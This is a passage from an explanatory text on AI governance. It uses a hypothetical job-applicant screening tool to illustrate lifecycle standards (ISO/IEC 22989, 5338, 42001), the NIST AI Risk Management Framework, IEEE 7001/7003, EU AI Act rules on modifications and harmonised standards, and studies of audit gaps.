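*Information technology* (2022), terminology standard 22989 from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Verification checks whether the developers built what the requirements describe, and validation checks whether the result suits its intended use. Unlike the OECD's list, this one has no separate stage for data, but it covers the period after release in more detail.

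A companion standard, ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), describes 33 processes that can take place during these stages. Most come from older standards for software and systems engineering. ISO/IEC 22989 links the continuous validation stage to systems that keep learning after release. Under 5338, the stage is also relevant to a model that never changes, because the applicants may change (data drift) or the employer's idea of a good candidate may change (concept drift).

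ISO/IEC 5338 does not prescribe a particular lifecycle. Stages can overlap, and a failed test can send a system back to design. But an organisation that claims to conform must carry out every process in the standard, or justify and document each omission.

The table below takes the screening tool through the OECD's seven phases, with re-evaluation added from the ISO/IEC list.

| Stage | Decision | Engineering method | Organisational method | Record for a later auditor |
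|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Whether to build the tool, and what its score should predict | Check whether past records can measure the proposed target | Impact assessment; consultation with applicants | Alternatives considered, and the reasons for rejecting them |
| Collect and process data | Which past applicants the model learns from | Compare each group's share of the data with its share of applicants | Contract stating which data employers supply and who may see them | Sources, dates and known gaps |
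| Build or adapt the model | Whose model to use, and which fairness measure to apply | Training constraints; withholding employment dates | Leaders approve the measure; lawyers agree terms with the model's supplier | Version history and supplier agreement |
| Test | Whether this version stays within the limits | Paired CVs; error rates for each group | Head of AI risk can hold the release | Test data, code and all results, including failures |
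| Release | Which employers may use the tool, and for which jobs | Limited permissions; filter for hidden text | Recruiter training; contract forbidding automatic rejection | Approved version, instructions and training records |
| Operate and monitor | When a change in results requires action | Monthly impact ratio; measures of drift | Named person who handles alarms and complaints | Scores, overrides, complaints and responses |
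| Re-evaluate | Whether to correct, retrain or withdraw the tool | Repeat the paired test on the old and new versions | Release review; decision on who is legally responsible | Comparison of versions and the reasons for the decision |
| Retire | When to stop, and what to keep | Close access; delete personal data that nobody needs | Tell employers; pass open applications to recruiters | Date, reason and an archived copy of the last version |

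The FDA, the American medicines regulator, has drawn a similar diagram, with technical and procedural considerations stacked together in each phase.

### Two mistakes that are expensive to correct later

The company has to choose a target, which is what its model learns to predict. Past hiring decisions are the easiest choice because every employer has records of them. In a hypothetical pool of 200 past applicants, 100 had a career break and 100 did not, and 40 people in each group would have done the job well. Recruiters hired 10 of the capable people with a break and 30 of those without one. A model that reproduces these decisions perfectly will pass the same 10 and 30 people.

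The engineers then test the model against the hiring records and find no mistakes. The model passes everyone recorded as qualified and nobody else, so it satisfies error rate balance and predictive parity. Among applicants who are actually capable, though, it passes 75% of those without a break and only 25% of those with one. An auditor would notice the difference in selection rates, 30% and 10%, but could not tell from them that the target had caused it.

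The employer doesn't know how the rejected applicants would have performed, and a better constraint or threshold won't supply that information. To get it, the employer might have to hire some low-scoring applicants and wait a year. It would then need new training labels, a new model, new limits and new tests. It could have avoided much of this at the planning stage by having every applicant complete a short sample of the work. Job performance ratings are a better target than past hiring, but the managers who write them may share the recruiters' prejudices.

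Unrepresentative data can also leave too few people from a group to test the tool reliably. Suppose five years of records cover 10,000 applicants, of whom only 50 are known to be both qualified and disabled. If the engineers set aside a fifth of the records for testing, the test set will include about ten such people. If the tool passes eight of them, its true pass rate for qualified disabled applicants could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would take about 250 such people, and at ten a year the employer would need 25 years to find them.

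Reweighing cannot solve this, because it adds no information about disabled applicants who differ from the few in the data. Buying more data may help, but it is harder than buying software, and ISO/IEC 5338 warns that the terms for contracting and accepting a dataset are very difficult to formalise.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Providers may not pass the sensitive data to other parties, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. This seems to make it hard for several employers to pool records of disabled applicants, although each could run the test itself and send the company only the totals.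 Because the data must be deleted, a later auditor may be unable to repeat the test on them. The company should therefore keep the code, the totals and the record the law requires of why it needed the data.

### What the OECD catalogue offers at each stage

A company looking for help with these early decisions may not find much. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI as of 17 July 2025. Of its 938 entries, 24 were trust or quality marks, which certify or label systems or organisations that meet certain criteria.

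The OECD sorts the tools in its catalogue into three types. Technical tools include software libraries for measuring bias, procedural tools include checklists, template policies and documentation standards, and educational tools include courses and guides. Most are technical or procedural, and educational tools are the least common. Procedural and educational tools are both organisational methods, so the catalogue does cover organisations, but it offers them far more checklists and templates than training in how to use them. Transparency is the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools deal with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability.

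The 24 marks most often cover verification and validation, and operation and monitoring. They cover planning, design and data collection much less often. Papademas and colleagues argue that this treats ethics as something to inspect after the main technical decisions, when it may be too late or too costly to correct faults. The marks are aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom at policymakers or the public sector.

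The study has limits, most of which its methods section acknowledges. It uses the OECD's labels without checking them, so a tool that helps with data but is labelled "validation" counts only as validation. The catalogue's inclusion rules may leave out whole kinds of tool. With only 24 marks, a few additions could change the pattern. The counts also don't measure how many companies use a tool or whether it works, so one widely used checklist might matter more than a hundred that are rarely used.

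MIT's *AI Lifecycle Stages* describes a project that found a similar pattern. The project used a language model to classify AI governance documents, and found that they mention risks more often in connection with deployment and operation than with data collection. This makes the pattern more credible because the documents are separate from the tools in the catalogue, although a language model can misclassify a text.

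The marks' late focus is less clearly a fault. A mark certifies an existing system, so assessors will usually arrive after it has been built. They can still ask for evidence from earlier stages, such as the alternatives the company considered when it chose a target. Papademas and colleagues similarly recommend that teams assess a system's effects before developing the model and document how ethical considerations influenced the design. If assessors don't ask for this evidence, a tool that perfectly predicts past hiring could earn a mark for accuracy.

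### Changes after release

Stage diagrams work best for products that are finished before they are sold, but a screening tool may change every week. Under the AI Act, a changed tool needs a new assessment if the change is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

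A substantial modification makes the tool a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. If the employer makes the change, the employer replaces the original company as the provider of that system. For tools that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies these rules to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft. In his main example, the retailer starts using the tool to choose existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely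 to be a substantial modification. He then describes four less obvious changes:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance across demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

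Schnurr does not classify these four changes, because the classification depends on what the initial assessment covered. The change of settings is perhaps the easiest to defend as routine, since the vendor built the settings and could have tested the range they allow. Replacing the model is much harder to defend, because even a more accurate model may have a different bias, as Gao and colleagues' tests suggest.

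This gives the provider a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible in the first assessment. A statement that "the model may change" would cover almost any change without assessing its effects. A more useful plan would let the company change the model only if the career-break penalty stays within two points and each group's error rates stay within stated limits. Changes within those limits would then have been properly assessed in advance, and any others would need a new review. Schnurr notes that, under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, so the new review need not start from scratch.

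Assessing one product at a time can miss changes in how several products work together. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. After a planned update improves the risk estimates for older patients, the unchanged ward system receives estimates unlike those its vendor used for validation, and its alarms may become less reliable. The same problem could arise if an employer used the CV score to decide how much weight to give a video interview scored by a different product.

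Monitoring after sale is supposed to catch such problems. Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and to check whether it still complies. Some of the data will have to come from employers. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and to inform the provider of risks. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

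A hiring tool's logs may be deleted before its most important results arrive. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but an employer may need a year or more to judge how well a new employee performs. If the employer deletes the tool's scores after six months, nobody can compare them with the employee's performance. The company's contract could require employers to keep scores for longer where data protection law allows, or to keep a version without names.

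### Models built by one company and adapted by another

The company that makes the screening tool may never have trained a model itself. It might send each CV to another firm's general-purpose model with instructions and receive a ranking. According to Schnurr, this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even if it leaves the model unchanged, because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose.

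No single organisation then knows the tool's whole lifecycle. The model's developer knows how it trained the model but has no contact with the applicants. The screening company knows its own instructions and tests but may not know what data the model was trained on. The employer knows whom it hired and how they performed but may know nothing about the model. ISO/IEC 5338 allows for separate organisations to own different stages, so its lifecycle still applies to such a tool. The practical problem is getting each organisation the records it needs from the others.

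The European Union's 2026 amendments deal with this in two ways. First, when a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate with that company. Where relevant, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Second, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and other components must agree in writing on what information, access and help the provider will get.

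The exemption is reasonable for a developer that genuinely does not want its system used in hiring. But it could also be convenient for one that prohibits this use in its terms and does little to enforce the prohibition. A screening company that ignored the prohibition would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the original developer's cooperation. The company should therefore settle whether it may use the model for hiring in the "build or adapt" stage, before it writes any code that depends on the model.

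Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody sets out to build a hiring tool. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Some human resources staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, but rank the candidates themselves. It is unclear whether this makes the company a provider. If so, many employers could become providers without realising it. Otherwise, a summary that leaves out relevant experience could influence a hiring decision without any of the checks in the table. Schnurr adds that the rules suit AI agents even less well, because an agent might start doing high-risk work that nobody deliberately assigned to it.

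An employer can reduce the uncertainty by deciding in advance which hiring tasks staff may give to the assistant. This is a planning decision, even though the employer did not set out to introduce a system.

### Who takes part, and whether to build at all

*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lifecycle in which affected people share decisions throughout. It has five phases: co-framing, co-design, co-implementation, co-deployment and co-maintenance. Citizens, subject experts and engineers together define the problem, choose data and designs, review early results and errors, test the system before use, and audit it afterwards. Communities have a veto, and standing committees of citizens can recommend changing, suspending or retiring a system.

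Co-framing would probably be the most valuable phase for the screening tool, because an applicant could ask why the tool should predict past hiring at all when the answer could still change the design.

The proposal comes from a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montréal, with 20 participants in total. Nine were mainly researchers, six worked in industry and five were civil-society advocates. No lay citizens took part, and nobody has tested the complete lifecycle in practice. The paper acknowledges both limits and that it did not examine how a community veto would fit with an organisation's own accountability. That question is especially difficult under the AI Act, which holds the provider responsible for a high-risk system. A company might reasonably accept a veto on releasing a tool, since stopping a release exposes nobody to a faulty system, but refuse to let a committee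 order a release. Participation also costs money, and one workshop participant said monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered community members' childcare and travel.

A more basic objection to stage diagrams is that they leave out the decision not to build. The OECD's list starts with planning a system and includes retirement only after operation, so a team that follows the list in order may never ask whether the project should stop.

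The objection is only partly right about the published models. ISO/IEC 5338 treats the choice between an AI system and a traditional one as a result of the inception stage. The first step in GSA's *Understanding and managing the AI lifecycle*, a guide for American federal agencies, includes determining whether AI will solve the problem. But both questions concern the choice of technology. An employer could decide that AI would solve its problem by producing a ranking quickly, and still have good reason not to rank people by machine.

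The employer also has options that may not need AI. With several thousand applicants for a few dozen posts, it could state the essential requirements more clearly, ask everyone two questions about the work, or draw lots among those who meet the requirements. Each has disadvantages. A lottery, for instance, ignores differences between qualified people, though it treats career breaks fairly. At the planning stage, the company should be required to compare such options and name someone who can end the project. Engineers are badly placed to make this decision alone, because there is no system to test yet and their jobs may depend on building one.

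### Where the two kinds of method depend on each other

In the table's data row, the contract with employers gives engineers the figures they need to compare groups, but it achieves little unless someone compares them. In the test row, the head of AI risk has no good basis for holding a release unless engineers have measured the penalty.

In the release row, the company's contract forbids employers to reject applicants automatically, but the company cannot enforce this rule unless the software records whether a recruiter opened each rejected CV. That record does not show whether the recruiter had time to read the CV. An employer that gives one recruiter 600 CVs to review in a day allows less than a minute for each, so the company would also have to check staffing.

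Methods also depend on decisions from earlier rows. The company can detect a change in the monthly impact ratio only if it kept the figures from the test period, and detecting a change is useful only if someone decided beforehand how large a change should trigger a review. If the company never recorded why it chose its target, the people who re-evaluate the tool may retrain it on newer hiring decisions and repeat the original mistake.

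These connections are most likely to fail when they cross from one company to another. The screening company can detect a fall in the pass rate of applicants with career breaks, but only the employer can reopen their applications. The two companies need to agree before release who will contact whom, how quickly, and what happens to the applicants the tool has already rejected.

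## Management-system standards and risk frameworks: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

An employer choosing between two tools for screening job applicants cannot sit in on the suppliers' release reviews or repeat all their tests, but it can ask whether each supplier follows a recognised standard. That standard may apply to the supplier or to the tool. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation works, such as testing every version against written limits, while a system standard sets requirements for the product, such as being able to explain a score to a recruiter.

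ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, is a management-system standard, so it deals mostly with how organisations work. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar focus, but it is non-binding guidance.

### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes it as the first international standard to specify requirements for an AI management system. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the Estonian standards body, explains that it applies to organisations of all sizes that develop AI, build it into products or use it. The screening company and the employer could therefore both adopt it. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

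- **Clause 4, context:** the organisation decides which activities and AI systems the management system covers, and whose expectations it has to consider.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning:** the organisation assesses risks, chooses controls and sets objectives.
- **Clause 7, support:** it provides money, competent staff, communication and documents.
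- **Clause 8, operation:** it carries out its plans and repeats the assessments when circumstances change.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation:** it measures results, audits itself and reports to top managers.
- **Clause 10, improvement:** it corrects failures and removes their causes.

The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 roughly follow the plan-do-check-act cycle. Clauses 4 to 6 cover planning, 7 and 8 cover doing the work, 9 covers checking it, and 10 covers acting on the results, which leads to new plans. The standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) have the same structure, so a company that already follows one of them can reuse its procedures for audits and documents.

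Clause 6 requires a risk assessment, which covers what could prevent the organisation from reaching its objectives, and an impact assessment, which covers what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society. The career-break penalty shows why both are necessary. If 15 of every 600 applicants fail only because of the penalty, the company may lose no customers, since employers will never find out whom they missed. A risk assessment based only on sales would rate the fault as minor, but the impact assessment must cover the effect on those 15 people. The organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42005 for the impact assessment, and must then take the result into account when it assesses risk.

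### The controls and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure that reduces a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings:

| Heading | Controls | What one of them could mean for the screening company |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Reviewing the fairness policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Giving engineers a way to report concerns |
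| Resources | 5 | Recording which data and outside models the tool uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing effects on applicants with career breaks |
| AI system lifecycle | 9 | Setting tests for each version |
| Data | 5 | Recording where past hiring records came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Telling employers about faults |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Defining what employers may use the tool for |
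| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agreeing who tests the underlying model |

No single control in ISO/IEC 42001 is compulsory. The organisation first works out which controls its risks require, and may design its own. It then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked anything. Finally, it produces a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies both their inclusion and the omission of any in Annex A. An employer that only buys AI tools could reasonably leave out controls on development, but a company that sends CVs to another firm's language model would struggle to justify leaving out the control on suppliers.

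A customer can learn more from this statement than from a certificate, but only if the company really does what it has written there.

### One control, from policy to evidence

One of the lifecycle controls covers verification and validation. It requires the organisation to define and document how it tests an AI system, and the criteria for using those tests. For the career-break penalty, the company could apply it like this:

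| Step | What the company does | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (clause 5) | Leaders promise that the tool will not mark applicants down for things unrelated to the job | Signed policy |
| Assessment (clause 6) | The team finds that the model may penalise career breaks, and estimates how many applicants would fail as a result | Risk and impact assessments |
| Choice of control (clause 6) | The company selects the control on verification and validation | Entry in the statement of applicability, with the reason |
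| Procedure (clause 8) | Engineers must test every version on 200 pairs of CVs, and the head of AI risk must hold any version with a penalty above two points | Written procedure and test code |
| Operation (clause 8) | A test finds a six-point penalty, and the head of AI risk holds the release | Test result, hold order and result of the repeated test |
| Checking (clause 9) | An internal auditor picks five past releases and looks for their records | Audit report |
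| Correction (clause 10) | The auditor finds that one version had no test, so the company changes its release software to block untested versions | Description of the cause and the correction |

The missing test in the last row is a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, even if that version treated everyone fairly, because the auditor compared the company's conduct with its own procedure. The standard gives no figure for deciding whether a two-point penalty is acceptable.

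### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, published in January 2023, describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness, and groups the work of managing risk into four functions. The "govern" function applies to all of an organisation's risk management, while the other three can apply to a particular system at particular stages of its lifecycle.

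- **Govern:** leaders set policies, assign responsibility and make sure that staff can raise concerns. For the screening company, this includes naming the head of AI risk.
- **Map:** a team describes the system's purpose, its setting and the people it affects. It might discover that some employers reject low-scoring applicants without opening their CVs. By the end, the company should know enough to decide whether to continue at all.
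- **Measure:** the team chooses measures, runs tests and records what it cannot measure, such as how well rejected applicants would have done the job.
- **Manage:** the company ranks the risks, decides what to do about each and plans how to switch the system off if necessary.

The functions need not happen in this order. For example, a paired test may show that applicants returning from military service also lose points, so the team returns to its description of who is affected.

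The framework divides the functions into categories and then into 72 subcategories, each describing a desired outcome. For example, one outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. The framework doesn't specify a fairness metric or a limit.

NIST's slides on its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* define risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Suppose one fault in a hiring system has a 50% chance of occurring and would wrongly reject 15 applicants, while another has a 1% chance and would wrongly reject all 600 applicants. The expected number of wrongful rejections is 7.5 for the first fault and 6 for the second. A company could still reasonably worry more about the second, since rejecting everyone would also be a disaster for the employer. The arithmetic helps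 the company compare the faults but doesn't determine how much risk to accept. NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its objectives.

NIST also points out that managing the risks of a system that replaces human work requires a baseline of human performance, which is difficult to establish systematically. A two-point penalty for a career break might be an improvement if the employer's recruiters used to penalise breaks more heavily. But most employers have never tested their recruiters with paired CVs, so they have no figure to compare it with.

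### What voluntary status means, and the framework in late 2026

The NIST framework is voluntary and has no certification scheme. A company can adopt the parts it likes and describe itself as "aligned with NIST" without anyone checking. An employer should ask a supplier that makes this claim which of the framework's outcomes it worked towards and what its tests found.

A voluntary framework can gain legal force when an employer requires it in a contract or a legislature rewards companies for using it. According to Dhiman, Colorado's 2024 AI law made both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 a possible basis for an affirmative defence, a reason a company can give in court for why it should not be liable. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so a company that had adopted either one mainly for this protection could no longer count on it. The 2023 federal executive order that promoted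 the NIST framework lost its force in January 2025, but the framework remained in use.

By August 2026 NIST was revising version 1.0 of its framework but had not replaced it. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. This instruction matters for hiring tools because version 1.0 lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, as one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The instruction does not mention bias, so NIST may keep that characteristic. Still, a company would be wise to write fairness requirements into its own policy, so that they continue to apply if NIST removes them from the framework.

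Most of the recent additions are profiles. A profile applies the framework to a specific setting or technology, according to NIST's text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. The generative AI profile of July 2024 covers 12 areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions. It is relevant to a screening company that builds its tool on a language model.

In April 2026, NIST announced a profile for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Sheh and Stanley (2026) promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps" in their concept note in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile is also meant to help operators communicate their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. Employers would benefit from something similar, since they too depend on suppliers whose work they cannot see.

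Another NIST document with a similar name belongs mainly to the agency's Cybersecurity Framework. The *Cyber SI Profile* describes this draft, originally called the Cyber AI Profile, which applies the framework to AI. It covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defence with AI. The public comment period has closed, and NIST is reviewing the comments.

A presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" ("SI") in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST is updating its communications, though the team responsible for the framework still had "AI" in its name at the end of September. Anyone looking for current guidance may have to search for both terms.

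### How the two compare

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Requirements for establishing, running and improving an AI management system | Guidance for managing AI risks and making systems more trustworthy |
| Unit assessed | The organisation's management system, within limits it sets | Risk management across the organisation and for each system |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The organisation, within the law and its contracts | The organisation, within the law and its contracts |
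| Certification | Possible, by an independent body | Not available |

The largest practical difference is that a company can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 but not against the NIST framework. An outside auditor can compare the company's records with the standard's fixed requirements and refuse a certificate. A company using the NIST framework has more freedom, which suits a small firm that wants to begin with the tests and add formal procedures later. The two also work well together, because the paired CV test can serve as evidence under both.

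Consultants and standards bodies publish tables, called crosswalks, that match the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 with the NIST functions and the articles of the EU AI Act. The leadership clause, for instance, corresponds to "govern". Dhiman, a technical programme manager, argues that such tables can mislead readers into thinking that following one document largely satisfies the others. The company might rate its screening tool as low-risk, and its management system could still meet the standard, but the tool would remain high-risk under the AI Act's list of uses. Dhiman proposes a single library of controls and evidence that keeps these differences visible, though nobody has yet tested this in organisations over time.

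The European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but EVS stresses that it does not replace laws or regulations.

### Standards for a property of the system: IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7003

Two standards from IEEE, the engineering association behind the value-based process described earlier, deal with particular properties of a system. IEEE 7001-2021 covers transparency and defines levels from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, certification bodies, accident investigators, and experts who advise in legal disputes.

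For users, level 1 requires documents that explain how the system works, with examples of how it will behave. Level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, the user can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4, the user can ask for an explanation of what it would do in a different situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to what the user needs to know.

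A screening tool could reach level 3 if it gives reasons for a score when a recruiter clicks on it. If the recruiter can also change a detail in the CV and see how the tool responds, it may reach level 4. A tester can check this by using the tool, without reading any minutes or policies. This only establishes that the explanation is available, so the company still has to check whether it is true.

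The levels for different groups are independent, so a tool could be highly transparent to recruiters but provide no information to applicants, who probably count as members of the public. The developer or the customer, not IEEE 7001, chooses which level a system needs, so the employer could specify in its contract what applicants should be able to find out.

IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias, requires developers to keep a "bias profile", a record of how they dealt with bias throughout the system's life. For the screening tool, this would include the groups it could affect, how well the data represent them, which tests the engineers ran and how they watch for changes after release. Although the record is about one system, the standard mostly requires procedures and sets no maximum for acceptable bias.

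A standard that concerns a system can still be procedural. A requirement to test each version with paired CVs is procedural, while a limit of two points on the penalty for a career break is a performance requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are procedural, and IEEE 7003 mostly is. IEEE 7001 comes closer to setting performance requirements, because each of its levels describes something the system must provide.

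### Conforming procedures and harmful systems

A company can meet procedural requirements and still release a harmful tool. If the maker of the screening tool had set its limit at ten points instead of two, the six-point penalty would have passed. The engineers would have run the test, the head of AI risk would have signed the approval, and the auditor would have found every record in place. Applicants with career breaks would still have lost interviews. An auditor might ask why the company chose ten points, but could not cite a lower limit from the standard.

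Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, examine this gap for robots and vehicles controlled by AI. They state that ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the safety or security of a system in use. To show what an ordinary audit might miss, they turned clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions and applied them to Meridian Robotics, a fictional company for which they also invented policies, records and internal messages.

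Meridian conformed on 143 questions (89.9%). The researchers then scored each practice from 0 to 4 on five qualities. They counted a practice as giving high assurance if its average score for monitoring, improvement and system-wide coordination was at least 2.5. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers (34.3%) met this test. Under four other versions of the test, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

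The researchers invented the evidence and chose the test, so these percentages do not describe real companies. Meridian's weaknesses are more informative. It had an independent emergency stop and had validated its robots' stopping distances, but it did not monitor how its AI models performed in use. It excluded its communication network from the management system, although the network carried the stop command. Its statement of applicability also listed controls as implemented without evidence that anyone used them.

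A careful auditor can catch the last of these. The choice of scope is harder to challenge, and a customer who sees only that a company conforms may not realise what it left out. The maker of the screening tool, for example, could limit its management system to the department that writes the software and exclude the one that buys hiring data.

However, seven of Meridian's answers were major nonconformities, which a certification body would normally require the company to correct before issuing a certificate.

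Surve and colleagues also applied their questions to a real accident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. It had lost track of the pedestrian, and remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators criticised how Cruise communicated and reported the accident.

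Public documents allowed the researchers to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and they found 50 nonconformities and one case of conformity. This result is less damning than it sounds because, as the researchers acknowledge, reports on an accident concentrate on what went wrong and rarely mention routine work that went well. The researchers also do not treat Cruise as a company that met the standard. Cruise could not have been certified at the time, since ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 two months after the accident. The case therefore cannot show that a conforming company would have avoided the accident, or that one could have caused it.

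It does show how little a finding of nonconformity reveals about the remedy. The researchers recorded one major nonconformity for the company's communication and another for the car's behaviour after the collision. Correcting the first means changing who reports what to whom, a problem that testing the car might never reveal. For the second, engineers have to change the control software and test whether the car stays still when someone may be underneath. An auditor could have asked whether Cruise had a procedure for identifying dangerous situations, but only a test or simulation of this situation would have shown how the car behaved.

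The evidence for the objection is weaker than it may seem, because neither case involves a conforming company that caused harm. The argument is still convincing. If the company decides how much risk is acceptable, a finding that it followed its own decision cannot show that the decision was right.

### Why a standard might leave out the threshold

The usual reply is that no fixed performance threshold suits every use of AI, but a standard can require procedures everywhere. ISO/IEC 42001 has to work for a hospital, an operator of a robot fleet and a maker of screening software. The accuracy that was good enough for the art installation would be too low for a system that detects people in front of a car. But all these organisations can name a responsible person, write down their systems' limits, run tests and correct the causes of failures.

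A universal threshold is even harder to set for fairness, because whoever sets it must also choose between conflicting measures. A fixed number can also become a target, which a company might meet just by passing fewer people from the favoured group.

This is a good reason to keep thresholds out of a standard for all organisations, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of a standard for a single use, where people can agree on what counts as failure. The four-fifths rule, despite its faults, gives American employers a rough threshold for hiring. Surve and colleagues point out that in industrial security, ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages security, while the IEC 62443 series defines security levels and requirements for components. NIST's planned infrastructure profile may also move towards more specific requirements. Sheh and Stanley list predictable behaviour and fail-safe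 operation among the needs it should address, but propose no figures.

Even a procedural standard can make it harder for a company to choose a convenient threshold, by requiring it to set the threshold before seeing the test results, give its reasons and record every change. The company that makes the screening tool would then have to explain in writing why, a week after the tool failed, it raised the threshold from two points to ten. This helps only if someone outside the company reads the explanation and can reject it.

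Customers can do some of this without waiting for a new standard. The employer could write the two-point limit into its contract, test each new version on its own pairs of CVs and refuse any version that fails. A large employer has the money and bargaining power to insist on this, but a small one probably does not. The applicants, who bear most of the harm, are not parties to the contract.

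## European standards for the AI Act and their legal weight

A small employer cannot make its supplier accept a two-point limit on the career-break penalty, but a law can set requirements for every supplier at once. The EU's AI Act will do this for hiring tools from December 2027, but only in general terms. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy and practices for detecting and correcting bias, without specifying how accurate a tool must be or which fairness measure to use. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but those that do gain a legal advantage, so the people who write them strongly influence what the Act means in practice.

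### How a standard gains legal weight

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards, according to a 2026 reply from the European Commission to the European Ombudsman. An essential requirement describes a result that a product must achieve, or a danger that its maker must deal with, but not how to do it. The AI Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

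A standard normally goes through these steps:

1. The Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation to write it, and lists the legal requirements it should cover. For AI, the Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC).
2. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes a draft. Its experts join through their national standards bodies.
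3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public enquiry. The national bodies vote and comment, and anyone else with an interest can comment through them.
4. JTC 21 revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and with its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. From then on, whoever follows the standard has a presumption of conformity.

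This presumption shifts the burden of proof, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about AI standards. Suppose an authority suspects that the screening tool's logs are too sparse for anyone to trace why it rejected an applicant. If the company followed a cited standard on logging, the authority has to prove that the logs fall short of the Act, whereas a company that designed its own logs has to show that they comply.

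An authority can rebut the presumption of conformity with evidence. The presumption covers only the AI Act requirements that the standard addresses, which an annex to each standard sets out clause by clause. It would not defeat an applicant's claim under anti-discrimination law. Governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after its citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

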